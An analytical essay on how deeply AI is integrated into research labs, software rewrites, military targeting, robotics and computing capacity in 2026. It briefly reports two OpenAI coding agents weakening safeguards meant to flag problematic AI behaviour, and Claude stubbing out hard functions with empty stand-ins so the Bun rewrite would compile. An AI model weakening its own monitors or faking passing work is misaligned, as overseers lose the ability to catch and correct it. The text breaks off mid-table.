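OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in two parts, in September and November. In the September part, OpenAI reported that its agents' total running time was below its researchers' working time until June. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

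The intern still needs a lot of help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from the November part. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring may be easier because a false alarm does little harm, while serving code has to work reliably as part of a large existing system.

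These rates depend on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. They understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work in October than in March, and overstate it if researchers had learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI warns that the comparison does not isolate changes in ability.

People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. According to Fortune (2026), a few users seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly.

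OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, agents raise output per person by about two-thirds (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). That gain is large, but much smaller than 3.1 extra days of work per person would imply if an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's. The question was hypothetical, so the researchers didn't have to make the trade.

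Working without agents may also become harder over time. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. If the agents became unavailable, researchers would need that help again, but the people who gave it might no longer be available.

Agents that work on a laboratory's code may also be able to change the code that monitors them, which is a form of integration leverage. EconoTimes reports a small example, in which two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

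### How much of Anthropic's research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI can each choose measures that suit them, so outsiders need a common list of the tasks involved in AI research. The standard American survey of occupations is too vague for this. One task it lists for computer scientists is to develop "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0, where people do not use AI, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves the result. The first ratings are Epoch AI's subjective guesses. Some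 tasks may disappear before anyone automates them. For example, AI systems that do research may not need to write each other memos.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If "leads" means what it does on Epoch AI's scale, people were still closely directing most of the research.

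Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder reports that engineers were delivering eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity was unclear. AI can evidently write most of a laboratory's code while leading only about a quarter of its research.

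Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) also studied the rest of the company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Sales staff were closing more deals per person, and the company was processing more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. This is better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, who may differ in other ways. But employees might adopt a tool just as a busy project begins, and the project could then explain the rise in output.

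Human attention now limits how much Anthropic can get from its agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have built tools to keep track of agents, so they probably read less of the work themselves. Agents could therefore gain autonomy without anyone deciding that they deserved it. Junior technical jobs have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, which may later leave it short of experienced reviewers.

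Faster employees do not speed up AI progress by the same amount. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much help from AI as its staff were getting. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an AI safety researcher disputes this estimate, which the researcher takes to imply that people would have to work about 40 times as fast. The researcher guesses that about 5 times would be enough, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. The October assessment of Anthropic that Mowshowitz summarised put progress at about twice its earlier pace. That fits the lower figures better, unless AI had become far more helpful in the meantime. If the lower figures are right, a laboratory could shorten the takeoff period considerably before AI had replaced its researchers.

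### The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

Programmers usually avoid rewriting large programs because it takes a long time and users get nothing new while they wait. In 2026 AI made it quick and cheap to rewrite both Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and the software that runs GitHub's Copilot coding agent.

| | Bun | Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the new version | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
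| Time taken | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human supervision | One engineer | Mostly one engineer, backed by a team |
| Estimated time without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

*Figures from Jarred Sumner for Bun, and from Engineer's Codex's "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (2026) for the Copilot agent.*

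Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which can catch many memory errors before a program runs. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

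The copies interfered with each other when they ran commands that affected shared files. Later, Claude made parts of the program compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner mostly dealt with such problems by changing the instructions and letting the agents redo the work. He spent much of the 11 days reading their output and looking for the next problem.

Several things made this job unusually easy to hand over. The old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a third language, so it worked on both versions. The agents could fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, since Sumner did not merge their work until every test passed. He also knew the program well enough to recognise a bad translation.

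Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. He had an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and an advantage over most programmers because he used an Anthropic model before its release. But people do use the new version. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it was running on the Rust version of Bun.

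The rewrite did not make Bun's team very dependent on AI. Sumner asked for a close translation, partly so that people who understood the old code would understand the new code. A team that let agents redesign a program from scratch might save just as much time but would find it much harder to go back to doing the work itself.

Small academic teams often wrote older scientific software without proper tests. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases from OpenAI and its academic partners in which agents worked on such programs. The agents could update the programs and make them faster, but much of the human work shifted to checking whether the results were scientifically right, so scientists could not leave the agents to work alone as readily as Sumner could.

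### Military targeting and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American forces used AI to help select targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That pace, about one target every 86 seconds, does not by itself show that people approved strikes without proper thought, because many officers presumably shared the work and planners may have chosen some targets well in advance.

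One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek says press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

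AI therefore clearly supported the campaign, but it is unclear how much it affected any particular decision. An officer might check a proposed target against new photographs, or might approve it because the last two hundred looked fine. In either case, officials could truthfully say that a human made the final decision.

The Pentagon has also been in a dispute with Anthropic over who controls the models it uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security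 risk.

A buyer that takes that argument seriously will want several suppliers, or models it can run and change itself. This would limit the power of any one company or model over the armed forces, but would do much less to limit their dependence on AI. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. The command is meant to begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo reported by DefenseScoop (2026).

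The designation may be weaker evidence of dependence than the government's argument suggests. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. If the government mainly wanted to punish the company, its stated fear of relying on a supplier may have been a pretext. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

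Governments can interrupt the supply of AI too. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable, the model used for the rewrite, was unavailable for a time because of American export controls. A firm that relied on Fable for its daily work would have had to switch models or wait. Such interruptions may encourage firms to keep a replacement ready, though the replacement will probably be another AI.

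### Why hospitals are slower

Hospitals have few of the advantages that Sumner had. An agent that breaks Bun fails a test within minutes and tries again. But when a system chooses the wrong dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the harm may take days to appear, and doctors may blame the illness. Hospitals also have no existing program that defines the right treatment for every patient, and nobody can run the same patient through two treatments to compare them. Even a tool that does well in tests may perform poorly in practice, as Epic's sepsis predictor did.

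Doctors have been quicker to let AI transcribe their notes. A doctor who has just seen a patient can spot most errors in a transcript immediately and correct each one in seconds. Hospitals may therefore increase their use of AI much faster than the autonomy they give it, using it heavily for paperwork while doctors still make nearly all treatment decisions.

The danger of mistakes cannot fully explain why hospitals have been slower to adopt AI, because mistakes in choosing military targets are at least as deadly, and the armed forces already use AI for that work. An army fears that its enemy will act faster, and its commanders can order thousands of people to use a new system. A hospital has no comparable rival, and it must satisfy regulators, insurers and doctors who may be personally liable. If this is right, strong competition could lead organizations to use AI for dangerous work well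 before it is reliable, and other sectors might adopt it faster under similar pressure.

### Whether other organisations will follow

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) compares how people inside and outside OpenAI use Codex, its tool for coding and other work. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it. Adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven, but the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who were not software developers. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025.

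This makes it harder to dismiss AI laboratories as places where programmers automate programming. But an ordinary law firm doesn't employ the people who built the tool, and it has to pay for every request. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' use at list prices, which outsiders would have to pay but which may be well above OpenAI's own costs. The published cases are also a biased sample, because engineers are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned. They show that an organisation can hand over a lot of work to AI within months, but they are poor evidence of how many organisations could do the same.

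The leading laboratories employ so few people that automating all of their work would not bring the economy noticeably closer to deep integration. But it could shorten the takeoff period for everyone else. AI is therefore most deeply integrated so far in the laboratories, where its use does most to help strongly superhuman AI arrive before deep integration.

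## Physical work: why robots lag behind software and what could close the gap

Physical automation, which means replacing manual and on-site human work with robots, vehicles and other machines, will probably take longer than automating office work, even if the same AI models end up running both. An AI laboratory can hand most of its programming to agents within months, because starting another copy of a program takes minutes. But a hospital that wanted AI to wash its floors, lift its patients and restock its cupboards would have to wait for each machine to be built.

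### What robots can do in late 2026

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model yet for turning camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The company tested it on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line, so it is hard to tell whether a factory would want to keep the robot.

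The model also did much better than an earlier model on some household tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing and running code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher,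 and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

These abilities are improving very quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates robot-control systems by their odds of beating a fixed older system. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. Playground has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells robot evaluations, and better odds against an older system do not necessarily make a robot useful. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time is more informative. It rose from 25% to 43% on five benchmarks over the same three months. Robots are still slow, though, and most of the tasks that Playground tracks on real robots remain unsolved.

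### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. Picking up a cup feels easier to people than playing chess because most of the work is unconscious.

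The observation still fits a model that can do research mathematics but not laundry, though it no longer applies to all movement. Every model that Artificial Analysis tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and the remaining difficulty is mostly in handling objects.

Part of that difficulty is that robots need knowledge people seldom write down. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. Once instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. In the same tests, four leading language models beat dedicated robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best dedicated system at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

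Robots also struggle with tasks that depend on touch. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Google's previous model succeeded at unscrewing a light bulb 92% of the time but at screwing one in only 36% of the time. To screw a bulb in, a robot has to line up the thread almost exactly and notice whether it has caught, whereas unscrewing one mostly requires turning it.

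### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but robots have no comparable source of data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model. To learn movement in the same way, a robot would need video matched with the exact commands sent to its motors. The largest such collection reported when Goldberg was writing held about one year of data, which people had spent most of a year gathering by steering robots remotely. At that rate, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take about 100,000 years.

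Two other sources of data have serious flaws. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but badly for handling objects, because small errors in modeling friction or how a material bends can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding clothes, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional footage.

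Goldberg therefore recommends getting robots into paid work as soon as possible and collecting data while they do it. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learned models with older engineering methods that calculate movements from geometry and physics. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to replace factory workers within a few years.

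The 100,000-year figure depends on data collection staying at its old pace. If 16,000 humanoids, about as many as manufacturers made in 2025, each recorded eight hours of varied work a day, they would gather about 5,300 years of data a year and close the gap in 19 years. Half a million would close it in about seven months. But few businesses will buy half a million humanoids before they are useful, and a fleet that repeated the same weld all day would add very little useful data.

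Robots might also need far less data of their own than Goldberg's comparison implies. Astra had only five practice runs at each task, and language models now rank first and second on Playground, ahead of every system designed to control robots. Their training on text and pictures evidently carries over to a good deal of physical work. The shortage of robot data probably still matters for dishes and laundry, because written advice on these chores, though easy to find, rarely conveys how a slipping plate feels.

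### Reliability, and the example of driverless cars

A 96% success rate is much lower than factories need. Suppose a car needs a kit of 20 brackets and the robot picks each one correctly 96% of the time. Only 44% of the kits would be right. For 99% of kits to be right, the robot would have to pick correctly 99.95% of the time.

People can cover for an unreliable robot if they notice its mistakes. A robot that attempts 360 picks an hour and succeeds on 96% of them fails about 14 times an hour. If each failure takes a minute to fix, one person can look after four robots. At 99.5%, the same person could look after 33, so a small gain in reliability can save a lot of labour. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and a person helps, which is good enough for parcels.

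Driverless cars took 15 years to go from finishing a desert race to offering rides to the public. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile course across the Mojave Desert. In 2015, Google gave a blind man a ride through Austin with nobody else in the car. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, and by 2025, according to Goldberg, it was operating in several American cities. Its cars still relied on people who logged in remotely when something unfamiliar happened.

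Companies spent some of this time improving the cars' driving and some of it proving that the cars were safe. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A company's cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a single death for it to be 95% confident that their death rate was lower. A thousand cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take five years to drive that far. Making the cars more intelligent would not shorten this test, though regulators could accept other evidence, such as rates of minor crashes, which are common enough to compare much sooner.

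Other robots may spread faster than driverless cars have. Warehouses can keep people away from their machines, and mistakes in folding towels don't injure anyone. But robots that lift patients or repair gas boilers would probably have to go through a process like Waymo's, with new safety questions in each new setting.

### Building the machines

Even a perfect robot has to cost less than the person it replaces. A $40,000 humanoid that lasts 10,000 hours would cost $4 an hour. If its hands cost $8,000 and last only 1,000 hours, they would add another $8 an hour. The AI that controls it also costs money. Playground projects that, if recent progress continues, the top system will within a year complete 90% of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, at about $12 per task. By comparison, a cleaner paid $30 an hour costs $2.50 for five minutes' work.

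Robot prices can fall quickly, however. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest is about $1,600. The paper's 2025 production estimates show how unevenly the industry has developed.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
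|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

*Estimates from Denain and Rivière.*

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 64,000 in 2026 and 16 million in 2030. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a very small number and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

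If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, new factories to make them would take six to nine months to build in China at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. An American car plant might be converted in as little as six months. To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, manufacturers would need around 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and up to 120,000 to run them.

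The next problem would be the supply of parts, especially reducers, the precise gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers could expand production, since reducers are far easier to make than computer chips, but that would take time too. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

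80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a much larger estimate, suggesting that the world's car factories, which now make about 90 million cars a year, could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. Car factories might well have room for that many eventually, but the estimate leaves out the wait for reducers and other parts. Denain and Rivière's estimate is more useful for the first few years, but it is probably too low if strongly superhuman AI arrives first, because they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion.

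### The case for an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have argued that AI could set off an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines at a growing pace. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides this explosion into three phases.

In the first phase, AI directs human workers. An apprentice wearing a camera and an earpiece could repair a lift while AI watched and explained each step. This requires no robots, so it could start soon after AI had the necessary knowledge. Office workers who had lost their jobs could move into this work. 80,000 Hours expects wages for manual work to rise at first, because manual work would be the bottleneck for the rest of the economy. But this phase could raise output only so far, because human workers can't be copied.

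In the second phase, robots and automated factories produce more robots and factories without human labour. Superhuman designers would help by designing robots that need fewer scarce parts or writing better software for cheap robots. Denain and Rivière note that software has often made up for poor hardware, for instance when the company Physical Intelligence got simple grippers to do high-precision work. The third phase would use atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things atom by atom. This phase is much more speculative, and the argument for rapid growth does not depend on it.

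The argument depends on constant returns to scale, meaning that an economy with twice as many workers, tools and factories can produce about twice as much. Today a country can build more factories but not more workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, so growth could continue without new ideas. This is partly why Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, where each new idea is harder to find than the last.

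80,000 Hours describes a standard growth model in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year, so that output doubles about every 2.6 years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

A small calculation shows what the doubling time depends on. Suppose it takes h hours of robot labour to make one robot, including its share of the mining, electricity and factory building. Each robot works H hours a year and lasts L years on average, and a share s of all robots work on making more robots. The number of robots then grows at a yearly rate of

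g = sH/h − 1/L

and doubles every ln 2/g years. Start with a stock of 2 million robots, half of which make other robots, and let each one work 6,000 hours a year. To reach a billion, the stock has to double about nine times.

| Labour to make one robot | Average life | Doubling time | Time from 2 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours | 2 years | 6.9 years | 62 years |
| 5,000 hours | 5 years | 1.7 years | 16 years |
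| 5,000 hours | 10 years | 1.4 years | 12 years |
| 2,500 hours | 5 years | 8 months | 6 years |

*All inputs are illustrative.*

If robots wear out after two years, most new ones only replace old ones, and growth is hardly explosive. Once robots last about five years, making them cheaper to produce matters more than making them last longer. Manufacturers usually get more efficient as they gain experience, so h should fall as the number of robots grows, and later doublings should be quicker. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week.

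Most of the robots would still arrive near the end. In the second row of the table, there would be only about 110 million robots after ten years. Billions of people do physical work, so even if each robot did the work of three people, humans would still do most physical work.

### Materials, energy and permission

The calculation assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain. If they could do every job except repairing one kind of mining machine, the people who repair those machines would limit the whole system's growth. The same bottleneck appears in Cowen's forecasts and in takeoff models where people keep some research tasks. 80,000 Hours accepts that the explosion might never start if robots cannot do, or are not allowed to do, enough of the jobs.

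Energy would matter more than raw materials, according to an analysis by Forethought that 80,000 Hours cites. If a working robot used 500 watts, a billion of them working 6,000 hours a year would need 3,000 terawatt-hours, about a tenth of the electricity the world generates now. Supplying that much seems achievable, though not quickly, and building the robots and their factories would take energy too. The ultimate limit is far higher, since Forethought calculates that 5% of solar energy could run 100 trillion robots if they were about as efficient as the human body. But in the first ten years, waiting for a new power line or a larger mine could easily delay the expansion.

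Denain and Rivière's wartime examples give some idea of how fast industry can respond when money is not a constraint. American fighter plane production grew by a quarter each year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, then nearly tripled each year. Building the synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years. Wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, but a government worried about unemployment might order them not to.

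Regulation is therefore probably the least predictable of these limits. The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform laboratories and governments very quickly, but accepts that building robots and refitting factories faces more barriers. It argues that AI could help overcome them, partly by dealing with bureaucracy. That would help with planning applications, but probably less with voters who oppose driverless lorries on their roads. Countries may also differ widely. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and China already builds factories in less than half the time Western countries usually take.

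### Two stages of integration

Deep integration concerns cognitive and operational work, so an economy could reach it with very few robots. AI would schedule the lorries, order the stock and identify which cables need replacing, while people drove the lorries, moved the stock and did the electrical work. If the AI stopped, nobody would know where to send the lorries, even though they would still have drivers.

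AI would reach the threshold later if manual work is counted too. Suppose that 60% of working hours are mainly cognitive, that AI does 90% of those, and that robots do 5% of the rest. Together they do 56% of all work. If only 45% of working hours are mainly cognitive, the total falls to 43%, even though AI does the same share of cognitive work. People who agree about every fact could therefore disagree about whether AI does "most of the economy's work".

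Integration will probably come in two stages, cognitive and operational work first, then physical work years later. Robots are improving fast enough that the gap could be shorter than it was for driverless cars, especially in warehouses and factories. But even Denain and Rivière's more ambitious figure, 10 million humanoids a year, is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

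So strongly superhuman AI will probably arrive before the second stage is complete, whether or not it arrives before the first is. With a two-year takeoff, manufacturers would barely have time to build their first wave of factories. Robots would have time to take over most physical work before strongly superhuman AI arrives only if the takeoff lasted well over a decade or there were a long deliberate pause. 80,000 Hours describes one such slower path, in which AI, technology and industry speed up together over 5 to 20 years, with chips and robots driving most of the change.

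The lag between software and robots would also limit the leverage AI gains from being integrated into the economy. Even if AI ran every payroll and power grid, people would still have to mend the cables and replace failed computers. The economy could not quickly do without AI, but AI would also depend on people until robots could maintain the power stations, the data centres and each other.

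## Computing capacity and cost: how many AI workers could be run

Software agents are much quicker to copy than robots are to build, but each running copy takes up part of a chip, so there might be too few chips for AI to take over most office work soon, even if firms wanted it to. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of the best models at once, or billions of copies of cheaper ones. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information).

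### From memory to running agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise how Epoch AI made the estimate. They count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code. They start with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. From the shipments projected for 2025 through 2027 they work out how many chips the memory could equip, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiply:

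agents = chips × agents per chip

The number of agents a chip can run depends on how much memory it has and how fast it can read that memory. The chip has to hold the model and a record of everything in each session so far. It also has to read both again for every new token it writes, so a chip with plenty of memory may still be too slow.

A worked example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives most of the figures needed to estimate how many AI sessions fit on one rack of chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, takes up 0.5 terabytes, and one copy serves every session on the rack. Each session of 128,000 tokens, a normal length for a coding agent, adds a record of about 4.5 gigabytes. The remaining memory therefore has room for around 2,900 sessions.

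It cannot serve that many at a useful speed. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest that users will accept. The rack can in theory read 576 terabytes per second, but real systems manage about 30% of that, or roughly 4.9 terabytes for each of the 35 steps. After reading the model, it has time to read the records of

(4.9 − 0.5) terabytes / 4.5 gigabytes ≈ 1,000 sessions

or 14 per chip. This leaves out the work of reading new material, which lowers the number, and a trick in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead, which raises it. The leading American models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so a chip could run fewer of them.

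*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that memory can also fill up while the processor and the connection to memory are both partly idle. This presumably gets worse when an agent waits for a slow program to finish, because the agent's record still takes up memory.

Epoch AI's figure of billions comes from applying the same method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much more efficient open model. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as the upper bound. The figure is useful for simple work, such as sorting invoices, but of little use for jobs that even the best models still fail at. All the estimates also assume that somebody builds data centres for the chips, and Li and Bye warn that construction could cause delays.

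### Why a running agent is not one worker

An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. So 33 to 171 million agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. Even the lower figure is more than the number of American knowledge workers, though the chips would have to serve the rest of the world too.

An hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) starts from a far lower count, 6.8 million digital employees, but estimates that they could write as much code and text as 68 to 680 million people. With ordinary desktop software they would be no faster than people, and perhaps slower, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task. An agent's hours at night are also worth little for tasks such as phoning customers,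 though it can still check expense claims then.

A single job may also need several agents. In the Bun rewrite, three copies of Claude worked on each file. Other agents spend hours on work that somebody then throws away.

The heaviest users offer a better guide to how many agents an office might need. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked. That is about 124 hours a week per researcher, or an average of 0.74 agents running around the clock. If all 100 million American knowledge workers used agents this heavily, an average of 74 million agents would have to run at once. At Anthropic's rate of six agent hours for every employee hour, the figure would be about 143 million. Neither company had replaced most of its staff, so these estimates cover agents working alongside people, not agents replacing them.

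The lower end of Epoch AI's range would therefore not be enough for American offices alone to use agents at OpenAI's level, and many of the chips will be used for other things. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, an assumption they call conservative. That would leave 7 to 34 million of the best agents for all the world's firms.

### How fast the price is falling

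These numbers are based on models needing as much computing power in 2028 as they do now, which is very unlikely. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of hard science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

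The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold per year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Based on 21,024 list prices, the price per token, adjusted for each model's ability, fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It did not fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

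Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while Zhu measured prices across the whole range of models on sale. A firm that wants AI to keep doing the same job can switch to the cheapest model that can do it, so Epoch AI's rate is closer to what that firm would experience. Zhu's result for completed tasks is also weak evidence against Epoch AI's, as Zhu acknowledges, because it applies token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months and covers few of the cheapest models.

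But exam questions and chess puzzles are much tidier than office work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that the price of real work includes failed attempts, checks and human approval, so it should fall much more slowly. This seems right, because if an agent's answer costs ten cents and a lawyer takes five minutes to check it, making the answer free would save the firm almost nothing.

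A short calculation shows how much the disagreement matters. If the price falls by a factor of f each year, it takes

ln G / ln f

years to fall by a factor of G. The most cautious count above, 7 million agents for customers, is about 11 times too small to give American knowledge workers OpenAI's level of use. Suppose that prices fall only because models need less chip time, so that a 13-fold fall lets the same chips run 13 times as many agents. The middle column of the table shows how long it would take to close the gap without any new chips. The last column gives the time for an agent that costs $1,000 an hour to become as cheap as a $50-an-hour employee.

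| Yearly fall in price | Time to close an 11-fold gap | Time from $1,000 to $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
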